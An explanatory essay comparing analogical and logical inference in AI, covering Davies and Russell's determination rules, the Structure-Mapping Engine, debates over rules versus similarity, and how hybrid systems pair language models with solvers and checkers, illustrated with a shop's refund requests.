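# Analogical and Logical Reasoning in AI, and Whether Hybrid Systems Can Combine Them

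## What analogical inference and logical inference are

Analogical inference is concluding that something holds of a new case because it held of a similar known case. A doctor reasons by analogy when prescribing a drug because it helped an earlier patient with the same complaint. Logical inference is deriving a conclusion from premises, the statements an argument starts from, by rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A pharmacist reasons logically when refusing to fill a nine-year-old's prescription because the drug's licence excludes children under twelve.

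AI researchers have written programs for both kinds of inference, and since the 1970s some have proposed combining them in one system. Logical inference is reliable but needs an explicit rule that fits the case. Analogical inference can suggest an answer in almost any case but cannot guarantee that the answer is correct. A hybrid system has one part that works by resemblance and another that applies explicit rules, and its designers hope it will cover as many cases as analogy while being as reliable as logic. Researchers disagree about whether hybrid systems achieve this, and the answer seems to depend a good deal on how designers join the parts.

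### A refund request, decided by rule and by comparison

Suppose a shop has a written rule: if a customer returns an unopened item within 30 days, the shop refunds the price. A customer brings back a sealed kettle after 12 days. The clerk can infer from this general rule and the facts of the case that the shop refunds the price. Logicians call this step modus ponens: from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q". It works for any subject because it depends only on the form of the statements. Nobody can accept the rule and the facts and consistently deny the refund.

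That guarantee holds only if the premises are true. If the clerk misreads the receipt, and the customer really bought the kettle 40 days ago, the reasoning is still correct, but the shop pays money it did not owe. The rule also specifies when the shop pays, but not that it pays *only* then, so for a return on day 31 neither "refund" nor "no refund" follows. To get a refusal, the shop has to add a premise, such as that it turns down any request that no rule grants. Programmers often build in defaults of this sort, which are conclusions that stand unless something more specific overrides them. Reasoning with defaults still uses rules, but it is no longer strictly logical in the sense above. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) gives the example "birds fly", which has exceptions such as penguins and birds with broken wings.

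Now a customer asks for a refund on an e-book three days after buying it, without having downloaded it. The rule covers returns of unopened items, but a customer cannot hand back a file, and the file was never sealed, so the rule gives no answer. The clerk remembers that last month the manager refunded a software licence that the buyer had never activated. Because the licence was also an unused digital product, the clerk refunds the e-book.

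The licence here is the source, the known case an analogy starts from, and the e-book is the target, the new case to which the clerk applies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the general form:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

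The premises of an analogical argument can give its conclusion anything from very weak to strong support. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used an argument of the same form to suggest that other planets might have living inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. That argument gives its conclusion very weak support. Because the two arguments have the same form, the difference in their strength must come from their subject matter, specifically how relevant the known similarities are to the inferred one.

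Courts constantly face this problem. A court that finds a precedent covering the facts must normally follow it. Where no precedent covers them, lawyers argue by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that such analogies range from close to remote and never bind the court. Knives are analogous to guns if the issue is weapons, and to teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. On the widely held view, the analogy depends on whether the reason for the earlier decision applies to the later case. If the manager refunded the licence because the buyer had never used it, that reason also covers the e-book. A refund given because the activation server was down that week would not support refunding the e-book, however similar the two purchases look.

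An analogy can fail when a resemblance is misleading. Suppose another customer asks for a refund on the same e-book, at the same price, on the same day, but has read it to the end. This request resembles the earlier e-book request much more closely than the software licence case did, but the clerk should probably refuse it. People are prone to this error, at least when they search their memories. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked participants to argue for a course of action in scenarios that paralleled films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario shared surface details with the film, 70% of participants retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Gentner adds that relying on surface similarity is more reasonable than it sounds, since things that look alike often work alike,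 and that experts in a field get better at finding cases whose underlying relations match.

A method is sound if it never reaches a false conclusion from true premises. Its coverage is the share of problems it can answer. If the shop receives 100 requests in a month and its rule settles 60 of them, the rule's coverage is 60%, and all 60 answers are correct as long as the clerk has the facts right. Comparison with past requests might produce an answer to all 100, but some of those answers will be wrong, and the clerk cannot tell which ones from the reasoning alone. Both measures matter when comparing methods, because a method that never gives an answer is sound but has zero coverage.

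Language models, solvers and checkers commonly do this work in AI systems. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, and developers often train it further to reason in steps. It will nearly always produce some answer to a refund request in ordinary English, so its coverage is very high. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) suggests that training data, sometimes along with a knowledge base the model can query, plays the role that memory plays for a person drawing an analogy. A solver derives answers from formally stated premises by logical rules. It cannot take the customer's email as input, so someone first has to write the 30-day rule and the facts of the purchase in a formal notation. A checker, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, tests whether a proposed proof or answer follows by the rules.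 Checking is easier than solving for the same reason that confirming a completed sudoku is easier than completing one.

### Why this is not the division between symbolic and neural systems

The difference between logical and analogical inference is separate from the difference between symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit statements, and neural networks, which compute with numerical weights adjusted during training. The two distinctions overlap in practice, with logic tending to go with symbolic programs and analogy with neural networks. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky put both in the title of a 1991 essay.

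Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a system matches a new case against what it has stored. Take the rule "if something barks and is furry, then it is a dog". An animal either meets the condition or does not, and the condition is more abstract than a description of any particular animal, since it leaves out size, colour and teeth. A system that works by similarity stores particular past animals in as much detail as the new one and looks for the closest, so its matches come in degrees. The same knowledge can be used in both ways. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when applied to a new monkey, and as the source of an analogy when applied to gorillas. On their account, the distinction does not depend on the medium a system uses, and both kinds of matching can be found in each medium.

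| | Works by resemblance | Applies rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic program** | The Structure-Mapping Engine, which draws analogies between two sets of formal statements | Theorem provers, which derive conclusions from axioms |
| **Neural network** | Networks that classify a new item by its closeness to stored examples | Networks built to carry out if-then rules |

A program can draw analogies without any neural component. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes one that takes two situations written in predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic, and matches them by structure mapping, which compares the relations among their parts and not their surface features. Given a description of water running through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and another of a hot coffee joined to an ice cube by a metal bar, it pairs water with heat and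 the pipe with the bar. It then proposes that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow, as the difference in pressure causes the water to flow. Although the program is formal, its conclusions are conjectures, and Falkenhainer and colleagues treat checking them against what is already known as a separate stage.

For the bottom row, John Kruschke described a network in 1992 that compares each new item with stored examples, and David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton built one in 1988 that runs if-then rules on banks of simulated neurons. Hahn and Chater argue that the most common type of trained network belongs in neither column, because it keeps no past examples to compare with and no rule to consult. Similar inputs do tend to give similar outputs, but that doesn't show that the network compares them, since similar rocks make similar splashes without any comparison. Nor does behavior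 that fits a rule show that the network consults one, since planets move as Newton's laws describe without looking the laws up. This standard is strict, and it is not obvious how it applies to a modern language model, which can have a written policy or a list of past decisions in its prompt while it answers.

Behaviour alone may not settle the question either. Hahn and Chater discuss a classification task in which a creature counts as a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A program could apply that as a rule, compare each creature with a typical builder, or pass the features through a very simple network, and it would sort every creature identically in all three cases. The designs would differ in other ways, such as how they learn and handle noisy input. Tenenbaum, a psychologist then at Stanford, went further in 1999, arguing that abstracting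 rules and comparing examples are both special cases of one general method of learning from evidence by the laws of probability.

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Aaron Sloman used "analogical" to describe a kind of representation, not a kind of inference. His *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975) discusses the many ways readers had misunderstood it. A map is analogical in this sense because its parts stand for parts of the country, and the relations among them correspond to relations among the places. The phrase "the city 53 miles north of Brighton" is not analogical, because it contains the name Brighton but refers to London, which does not contain Brighton. Sloman called this second type of representation "Fregean", after the logician Gottlob Frege, and held that reasoning with maps and diagrams can be as rigorous and valid as reasoning with formulas. So "analogical" in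 that literature does not mean uncertain.

### How designers join the two

In a propose-and-check system, one part suggests answers and a checker accepts or rejects them. A language model might draft a reply telling the customer that the shop takes returns for 45 days. The checker holds the 30-day rule in formal notation and rejects the draft, and the model tries again. If the formal rule is correct, bad suggestions only cause delay. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks a model's answers against an AWS customer's written policy in this way. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (AWS, 2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. *interwhen* (2026) describes how a language model can write the checking programs itself. The goal is for each program to match its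 rule on every input (soundness) and for every rule to have a program (completeness). The model also writes a proof in Lean that each program agrees with a formal specification. But the model derives that specification from the policy, so if it misread the policy at that stage, the proof would still succeed.

In a translate-and-solve system, a language model writes the problem in a formal language and a solver answers it. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, built one for written policies such as airline baggage fees. A strong language model, Claude Opus 4.7, turned each policy into a logic program once. For each query, a smaller model then extracted the facts, such as the weight of a bag, without seeing the policy, and the solver Clingo worked out the result. On 300 airline questions, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got 38% exactly right when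 it read the policy and answered directly, and 100% when it extracted facts for the pipeline. There was no such gain on a set of workplace-conduct questions, where both methods scored between 93% and 97% with all four models tested. Those rules are simple to apply once somebody has judged whether the conduct fits the description, and the language model still makes that judgment.

The income-tax results are the most instructive, I think one could say, for what this design can lose.

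All four models scored 31% with the pipeline and 10% or less without it, although they differ greatly in size. The four runs used the same translated program, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that translation left gaps in some of the policies. The program probably limited all four scores, because a solver cannot apply a rule that the translation left out.

Other groups work on the translation step. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a smaller model to copy a frontier model's translations of policy language into formulas for Z3, a widely used solver. *SCOPE* (2026) leaves more of the judgment to neural networks. Small models decide single conditions, such as whether a message contains a threat, and ordinary code combines the results. Its developers also generate counterexamples to find where the program departs from the policy.

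Routing means sending each problem to whichever method suits it. The shop could send any request with a purchase date and a physical item to the solver, and send the e-book to a language model that compares it with earlier decisions. Nair and colleagues envisage something similar, with a solver handling the queries that fall within the scope of a policy. The combined system can handle as wide a range of requests as the language model, but only the solver's answers carry any guarantee. A person or program must also decide where each request goes, and if a language model sorts them by resemblance, a misleading resemblance can send a request to the wrong place.

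Finally, developers can try to build both abilities into one network. The shop would put its policy and a file of past decisions into the prompt of a single language model and let it apply the rule or compare cases as the request demands. This is a hybrid only in a loose sense, since no separate part applies the rules or checks the answer before the customer sees it. The models that answered directly in the experiment by Nair and colleagues worked roughly this way, with the policy in the prompt and at most one worked example. When the tax questions were paraphrased or given a cheerful or frustrated tone, every one of these models fell to zero accuracy, while the pipeline with the solver kept between 24% and 29%. All four were open-weight models well behind the strongest of 2026, so these scores probably understate what a single network can now do with a written rule.

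## When an analogy is a valid argument

Schaumann's inference from morphine to meperidine and Reid's from the Earth to the other planets have the same form, but Schaumann's is far stronger. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Todd Davies and Stuart Russell looked for the background knowledge that explains the difference. They wanted a method for building systems that reason by analogy only when they should. They found that some analogies become valid deductive arguments once a missing premise is added, and they worked out the form of that premise.

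### Two matching Mustangs

Let S be the source, T the target, P the features they share, and Q the feature the reasoner wants to carry over to T. An analogical argument then has the form: P and Q hold of S, and P holds of T, so Q holds of T.

If two things are alike in some ways and one has a further property, it does not follow from this alone that the other has it too. In Davies and Russell's example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, that is a good reason to think Bob's is too, but if John's car is red, that is hardly any reason to think Bob's is. Both arguments have true premises and the same form.

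The argument about price and the argument about colour compare the same two cars and start from the same shared features. Similarity therefore cannot explain the difference between them, although philosophers and AI researchers had often treated an analogy as more plausible the more similar the two cases are.

One might instead treat the analogy as a generalization from a single example, but Davies and Russell argue that the usual tests for generalizations don't separate good analogies from bad ones. In the car example, the reasoner first concludes that all cars of this kind are worth $3,500, then deduces the value of Bob's car, so all of the doubt lies in the generalization. The usual tests are how many instances support the generalization, whether there are counterexamples, and whether the property is of a type that generalizes at all. Someone who has studied one red robin may have noticed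 that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. Each observation has one supporting instance and no counterexample, yet nobody expects the next robin to have the scratch.

The argument depends on whether P is relevant to Q, and Davies and Russell set two conditions on any account of relevance. The first, which they call the justification problem, is to find background knowledge that makes the conclusion follow when added to the premises. The rule "every car of this kind is worth about $3,500" does this, but anyone who knows it can price Bob's car without having heard of John's. The second condition, the non-redundancy problem, therefore requires that the background knowledge not settle the question from facts about the target alone, so that the source adds something the reasoner did not already know.

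### The missing premise

Their solution is to assume only that either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has Q:

(∀x P(x) → Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) → ¬Q(x))

∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A reasoner can accept this premise without knowing which half is true.

Let P be "is a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition" and Q be "is worth about $3,500". The premise is that either every car with P has Q or every car with P lacks Q. John's car has both P and Q, so the second option is false and every car with P has Q. Bob's car has P, so it is worth about $3,500.

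Every step here is deductive. Inspecting one car is enough because the premise already rules out the possibility that some cars with P have Q and others don't. The premise also meets the non-redundancy condition, since it doesn't give the price of Bob's car without information about John's. The premise is false for colour, because some of these Mustangs are red and others are not.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and for these Davies and Russell borrow a form from the theory of databases:

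∀x,y F(x) = F(y) → G(x) = G(y)

Any two things that agree on F also agree on G. In the car example, F is the combination of make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and G is the value. The reasoner doesn't need to know the price beforehand, because whatever John's car is worth, Bob's is worth the same.

Both formulas are special cases of what Davies and Russell call a determination rule, a premise on which one set of features settles another, without specifying how. Their general definition is, in slightly simplified notation:

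∀y,z [(∃x A(x,y) ∧ B(x,z)) → (∀x A(x,y) → B(x,z))]

Here x is a case, y is the values of its relevant features, and z is the outcome. The symbol ∃x means "there is some x" and ∧ means "and". If any case with features y has outcome z, then every case with features y has outcome z. Features and outcomes can be yes-or-no. In one example, a student athlete's school, year, sport and sex determine who the coach is and whether the athlete has to do sit-ups.

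An ordinary if-then rule is a stronger claim than a determination. If P implies Q, then P determines Q, but people often know that P determines Q without knowing what P implies. For example, they know that nationality largely determines native language, although no theory could predict a language's grammar and vocabulary from facts about the nation that speaks it.

### A program that reasons this way

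Davies and Russell describe how to add determination rules to a logic programming system, which answers questions by searching stored facts and if-then rules. Suppose the question is what language Jack speaks. The database records that Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male and six feet tall, and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female and five feet ten, and speaks English. The system also holds the rule that nationality determines native language, except for the Swiss. If it finds no stored answer and no if-then rule that gives one, it proceeds as follows:

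1. It finds a determination rule whose outcome is native language, and so learns that nationality is the relevant feature.
2. It looks up Jack's nationality, which is British.
3. It searches for somebody else who is British, and finds Jill.
4. It looks up Jill's language and returns English.

Giuseppe resembles Jack more closely than Jill does, but the program never considers him. The program can also combine analogical steps with ordinary deduction. If the database gave Jill's birthplace as London but not her nationality, the program could derive her nationality from a rule connecting the two and then continue.

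The method also saves work. A program that priced cars using a separate if-then rule for each of 7,500 models would try 3,750 rules on average before reaching the right one. With one determination rule and a stored example of each model, it would need four steps by Davies and Russell's count.

For the shop's refund requests, the premise might be that the kind of product and whether the buyer has used it determine whether the shop gives a refund. Last month's refund on the unused software licence would then settle the request about the unopened e-book, since both are unused digital products. It would not settle the request from the customer who finished the e-book, however much the two e-book requests look alike. That would require an earlier decision about a used digital product.

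### Where determination rules come from, and rules that mostly hold

An analogy backed by a determination rule is only as reliable as the rule. Two cases that agree on the relevant features but differ in outcome are enough to refute it. A Belgian who grew up speaking Dutch and another who grew up speaking French refute the rule that nationality determines native language, even if the rule makes an exception for the Swiss. Adding a feature, such as region, can repair the rule, but each added feature leaves fewer past cases that match. A rule that required a match on every detail would never be refuted, but no past case would match, so it couldn't support any analogy. The designer therefore has to trade soundness against coverage when deciding how many features to require.

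Many useful rules hold only for the most part. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance*, Davies (1988) proposed a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity, and held that an analogy is sound to the extent that the determination or uniformity holds. Suppose that 90% of a country's citizens speak its main language natively and the other 10% speak various other languages. A program that copies the answer from one randomly chosen citizen to another will be right about 81% of the time, because both citizens have to belong to the majority (0.9 × 0.9). A program that always gave the main language as its answer would be right 90% of the time. Consulting several citizens and using their most common answer would make up most of the difference.

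Davies and Russell acknowledged that they had not solved the problem of how a system gets its determination rules. They listed four routes: deducing a rule from other known facts, estimating from a set of cases how far one feature determines another, inducing a rule from specific if-then rules, and generalizing from narrower determination rules. They reported promising early results in market forecasting and machine fault diagnosis from programs that learned such rules from examples. But a rule estimated from cases is itself a fallible generalization, so the doubt about each analogy becomes doubt about the rule.

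Determination rules still seem useful, because people can examine a rule once and then rely on it many times. An expert can also often state such a rule without being able to state the detailed rules underneath. Davies and Russell suggest that someone building an expert system would find it easier to ask which factors go into a decision than to get a complete theory of how they combine.

### Structure mapping on the solar system and the atom

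Often nobody has a determination rule. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they had no premise that certain shared features determine how a system's parts move. Other researchers have therefore studied how a reasoner finds and extends an analogy without a guarantee that the conclusion follows. Haraguchi and Arikawa (1987), in *Reasoning by Analogy as a Partial Identity Between Models*, did this in logic programming by pairing the objects of two domains and rewriting the rules of one for use in the other. They noted that the results do not always follow logically from the program's facts and rules. The most influential account is structure mapping, which Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* as a theory of how people interpret analogies.

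Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the sun attracts a planet"). Higher-order relations connect whole statements, as when one fact causes another. Her theory has three rules for carrying knowledge from source to target: discard attributes, try to keep relations, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. She calls the third rule systematicity. Overall resemblance matters little. For example, people don't consider 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 a better analogy than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

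Systematicity explains why people apply "the sun is more massive than the planet" to the nucleus and the electron, but not "the sun is hotter than the planet". Mass, distance, attraction and revolution depend on one another. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it, and if the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. Temperature is not part of that system, so people leave it out.

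Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1986) ran the Structure-Mapping Engine, the program that implements the theory, on this example. The solar system description included the mass difference, the attraction, the planet's revolution, a statement that the first two together cause the third, the temperature difference, and the sun's yellow color. The atom description included the mass difference, the attraction and the revolution, but nothing about causes. The program works in four stages.

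1. **Local matches.** The engine pairs statements that use the same relation: attraction with attraction, revolution with revolution. Both "greater than" statements about the solar system match the single one about the atom. It then pairs the things these statements are about, such as the sun with the nucleus. Relations must match by name, but quantities need not, so temperature can pair with mass.
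2. **Consistent sets.** The engine combines local matches into the largest sets that obey two constraints. Nothing in one domain may correspond to two things in the other, and if two statements match, their parts must match as well. The atom's mass difference cannot correspond to both of the solar system's differences at once, so these matches end up in separate interpretations.
3. **Projected inferences.** For each interpretation, the engine looks for statements about the source that connect to the matched part and have no counterpart in the target. It finds the causal statement, substitutes the corresponding objects, and proposes that the nucleus's greater mass, together with the attraction, causes the electron to revolve around it.
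4. **Scoring.** The engine ranks the interpretations. In the version that Falkenhainer and colleagues published in 1989, each match passes 80% of its evidence down to the matches between its parts. Objects that sit beneath a large connected structure therefore accumulate the most evidence, and this is how the program implements systematicity.

The interpretation just described had a weight of 0.99. A second one, which paired the same objects but matched the solar system's temperature difference with the atom's mass difference, had a weight of 0.01 and projected no inferences. A third, which paired the masses of the sun and the planet with those of the electron and the nucleus, had a negligible weight.

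Falkenhainer and colleagues use the scores only to rank interpretations, so the 0.99 is not a probability that the inference is true. The engine has no knowledge of physics and no rules of inference. It checks a projected statement only for a certain kind of contradiction: if the target description already has A greater than B, the engine discards a projected statement that B is greater than A. The top-scoring interpretation also rests on a description of the atom, with an orbiting electron, that quantum mechanics has since replaced. A user who extended the comparison to helium, which has two electrons, might infer that the electrons attract each other as planets do, when they repel each other.

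Gentner deliberately left plausibility out of the matching stage. She argued that if a matcher accepted only what already seemed plausible, analogies could not convey new information. Bach notes in *Analogical Cognition* (2012) that whoever evaluates the result can ask both whether it is true and whether it serves the reasoner's purposes.

The engine also depends heavily on the descriptions people give it. The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the hard part of making an analogy is writing the two descriptions, which people did by hand. In the atom example, someone had already chosen to describe both systems with the same words for attraction and revolution. I think this is a fair criticism of the claim that the program discovers analogies, but it matters less for the claim that it models how people match the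 two sides of an analogy.

Davies and Russell's determination rules require the reasoner to know in advance which features matter, and their program goes straight to a suitable source. The Structure-Mapping Engine instead treats connections within the source as a sign of relevance, so it can work where nobody has a determination rule, but its conclusions are not guaranteed. It also has to search for the match. Most of its steps take little computation, but in the worst case, with large descriptions and little structure, the number of combinations it has to consider grows factorially.

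### Whether rules and similarity are distinct

Structure mapping makes the line between analogy and rule look gradual. Gentner compares "the atom is like the solar system" with "the atom is a central force system". The source in the second sentence is already abstract, so the hearer doesn't have to discard concrete details such as the sun's color. Falkenhainer and colleagues remark that applying such an abstraction is very close to applying a rule. At the other end of the range, Gentner and Markman (1997) argue in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* that people use the same alignment process for ordinary similarity as for analogy.

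Psychologists have argued about whether the mind contains two separate reasoning systems. *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996), by Steven Sloman (not the Aaron Sloman who wrote about maps), argues that it does. On his account, an associative system works by similarity and closeness in time, while a rule-based system operates on symbolic structures with variables and logical content. Both can work on the same problem and reach different answers, and the rule-based system can suppress the associative answer without getting rid of it.

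Sloman's main evidence is that people sometimes feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once, which he calls Criterion S. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% choose the feminist bank teller. On the usual reading, that answer cannot be the more probable one, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sloman points out that people who accept this argument still find their original answer compelling.

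Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that Sloman had treated several distinctions as one, although they classify cases differently. He associated the rule-based system with sequential steps and strict constraints, and the associative system with many soft constraints acting together. A Bayesian network, a program that links propositions and updates their probabilities, combines many soft constraints but also explicitly follows the rules of probability, so it fits both systems. Solving the Linda problem correctly requires applying one rule once, so it is rule-based but not sequential. Gigerenzer and Regier advised Sloman to define associative inference only by overlap of features and closeness in time.

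Gigerenzer and Regier also gave other explanations of Criterion S, including that some of the Linda result may come from wording. In studies they cite, 30% to 40% of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and about 18% seem to take the other option as asking how likely Linda is to be a feminist, given that she is a bank teller. Choosing the feminist bank teller is reasonable on either reading. These figures come from different studies, but even added together they cover only about half of participants, while 80% to 90% choose that option. Gigerenzer and Regier also acknowledge that some researchers looked for an effect of wording and found none.

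Their other examples are harder to answer. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Choices that count as errors in propositional logic can be correct under a probabilistic theory of gathering evidence, so the conflict may be between two sets of formal rules. In the three doors problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Whether switching helps depends on one's assumptions about how the host chooses, and each answer is valid under its own assumptions. People feel torn here too, but nobody would propose a separate mental system for each answer.

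Gigerenzer and Regier's reply seems to weaken Sloman's evidence more than his thesis, which they called appealing. The dispute has continued. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend a distinction between two types of process, list critics' objections, including that a single system could account for the same evidence and that intuitive and deliberate judgments are both rule-based.

If everything is rule-based, the distinction between rules and similarity is empty. Any measure of similarity can be written as a rule, and Hahn and Chater show that any rule can also be written as a measure of similarity. Given a rule R that assigns an output to each input, one can define the dissimilarity of two inputs as 0 if R gives them the same output and 1 if it does not. Following the rule then looks like grouping things by similarity. Hahn and Chater answer that this measure is not similarity in any ordinary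 sense, because similarity depends on shared properties and comes in degrees. This measure has only two values and treats a poodle and a wolfhound as perfectly alike if R calls both of them dogs. Writing a measure of similarity as a rule describes how a system carries out its comparisons, but leaves open whether the system compares new cases with stored ones.

Their own distinction, between strict matching to something more abstract and partial matching to something equally detailed, yields four possibilities:

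| | Stored item more abstract than the new case | Stored item as detailed as the new case |
|---|---|---|
| **Match is all or nothing** | A rule | A memory bank, which recognizes only exact repeats |
| **Match comes in degrees** | A prototype: a list of typical features, only some of which a new case needs | Comparison with similar past cases |

The program that worked out Jack's language does not fit neatly into any of these cells. It took its answer from Jill's record, which is a stored particular, but it matched Jack with Jill strictly, on nationality alone, as a rule would. Hahn and Chater hold that reasoning from similarity is never certain, and this example is consistent with that, because the certainty comes from the determination rule, not from how alike Jack and Jill are. The inference is analogical because it carries an answer over from a known case, and logical because the conclusion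 must be true if the premises are. The two kinds of inference therefore overlap when a reasoner knows which features settle the question.

It is hard to tell from experiments whether people are following a rule or comparing a new case with stored ones, partly because both categories are so broad. Hahn and Chater single out extrapolation as strong evidence against comparison with stored cases. Participants learned to press a button for longer when they saw a larger stimulus. When they then saw one larger than any in training, they pressed for longer than they ever had before. Copying the nearest stored case would have produced a shorter press. But this doesn't show that they used a rule, since a neural network with only one input and one output could learn to do the same. In some classification experiments, researchers have found effects of both rules and similarity.

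Experience with programs gives clearer evidence that comparison with a limited number of past cases depends on knowing which features matter. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, gives a new case the label of the most similar stored one. With unlimited stored cases, its error rate is less than twice that of the best possible method. But the number of cases it needs to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features, because a car's colour counts as much as its engine. Hahn and Chater report that no automatic method of weighting features is best for every task, and that where past cases are few, a system has to draw on background knowledge. Sophisticated programs that reason from cases, including some in law, therefore depend on large amounts of prepared knowledge about which features matter. A determination rule is one way to write down such knowledge.

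## Arguments over whether a hybrid keeps the strengths of both

Most proposals for hybrid systems join analogy and logic more loosely than a determination rule does. Their designers put the two methods side by side and expect each to make up for the other's weaknesses. Whether this works depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how much a designer should build in and how much the system should learn, which researchers have debated for decades.

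### Minsky's case for combining them

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky blamed both camps of AI research for the weaknesses of their programs. He thought symbolic researchers cared too much about consistency and proof, while neural network researchers wanted to build in as little structure as possible and hoped one design would work for everything.

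Minsky objected that a logical rule applies only to cases that meet its conditions exactly. It does not apply at all to a near miss, such as the shop's unopened e-book, so a program that reasons only by logic cannot use hints, metaphors or analogies. Minsky also doubted that general statements about everyday life are ever strictly true. He suggested reading "for all X, P(X)" as the weaker claim that assuming P is likely to be useful for certain goals, in the current context, with suitable methods of inference.

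Commercial programs of the time ran on if-then rules, and when a program failed, the programmer added another rule. This usually worked at first, but as the rules accumulated, each new one became more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. When no rule fits exactly, the obvious remedy is to apply the rule whose conditions come closest, which relies on similarity. For cases where several rules fit equally well, Minsky suggested checking which method had worked in similar past situations.

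Minsky did not think resemblance was enough on its own either, because what counts as similar depends on the purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in, but not for carrying upstairs if one is much heavier. He wanted programs to classify things by what they are good for as well as by how they look, whereas Davies and Russell relied on a premise about which features matter.

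The neural networks of 1990 had too little short-term memory. Solving a hard problem often requires saving a partial result, trying an approach, and going back to the saved result when the approach fails. A uniform network uses the same units for every step, so each step disturbs what the previous one stored. Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, fails for the same reason. Minsky thought more memory would easily fix this. He worried more about what he called opacity, meaning that other parts of the system cannot access the knowledge stored in a network's numerical weights.

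Minsky's remedy was a system of many specialised parts, with other parts to manage them. When one method gets stuck, a manager moves the work to another. Managers don't need details of how the specialists work. Minsky thought too much detail would overwhelm them, so they rely on summaries of what each specialist seems to do. He said much less about how a manager learns which specialist to choose. That is a serious gap, since a system that often chooses the wrong one can do worse than its best specialist would alone.

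Minsky also predicted that uniform networks would work well up to a point and then begin to fail on larger problems, unless they gained some way of turning what they had learned into distinct, reusable concepts. He named no scale and allowed that the point of failure might lie beyond any size people would need, which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

Networks have since grown much larger, and they solve problems that Minsky thought needed symbolic machinery. Their design has also changed from the one he described. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun describes the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a stack of associative memory modules. Models that reason in steps also write their partial results as text and read them back. Minsky seems to have been right that networks lacked memory but wrong,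 at least so far, that they would need a separate symbolic part to use it.

### How much a checker can rescue

Systems that pair a language model with a reliable checker make a strong case for hybrids. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and gives a wrong answer otherwise, while the checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the system solves the problem about 89% of the time. The rest of the time it gives no answer, and it never gives a wrong one.

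This depends on the attempts being independent. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 20% per attempt, but ten attempts solve no more than one does. If it has a 40% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, the average is again 20%, and ten attempts solve about 50%. Real models probably fall somewhere in this range, since a model that misreads a problem once is likely to misread it the same way again. A designer can't tell from an average score how much retrying will help, and has to measure it.

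Checkers are often imperfect too. Suppose the checker still accepts every right answer but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts by the same model, 200 are right and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong attempts, 40 pass, so 200 of the 240 accepted answers are right, or 83%. If the same checker is used with a much weaker model that is right 1% of the time, 10 of 1,000 attempts are right and pass, along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 17% of the accepted answers are then right.

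Here is what happens when the system tries up to ten times, with independent attempts, and stops at the first answer the checker accepts:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Wrong answers that the checker passes | Problems that get an answer | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 5% | 94% | 83% |
| 1% | none | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

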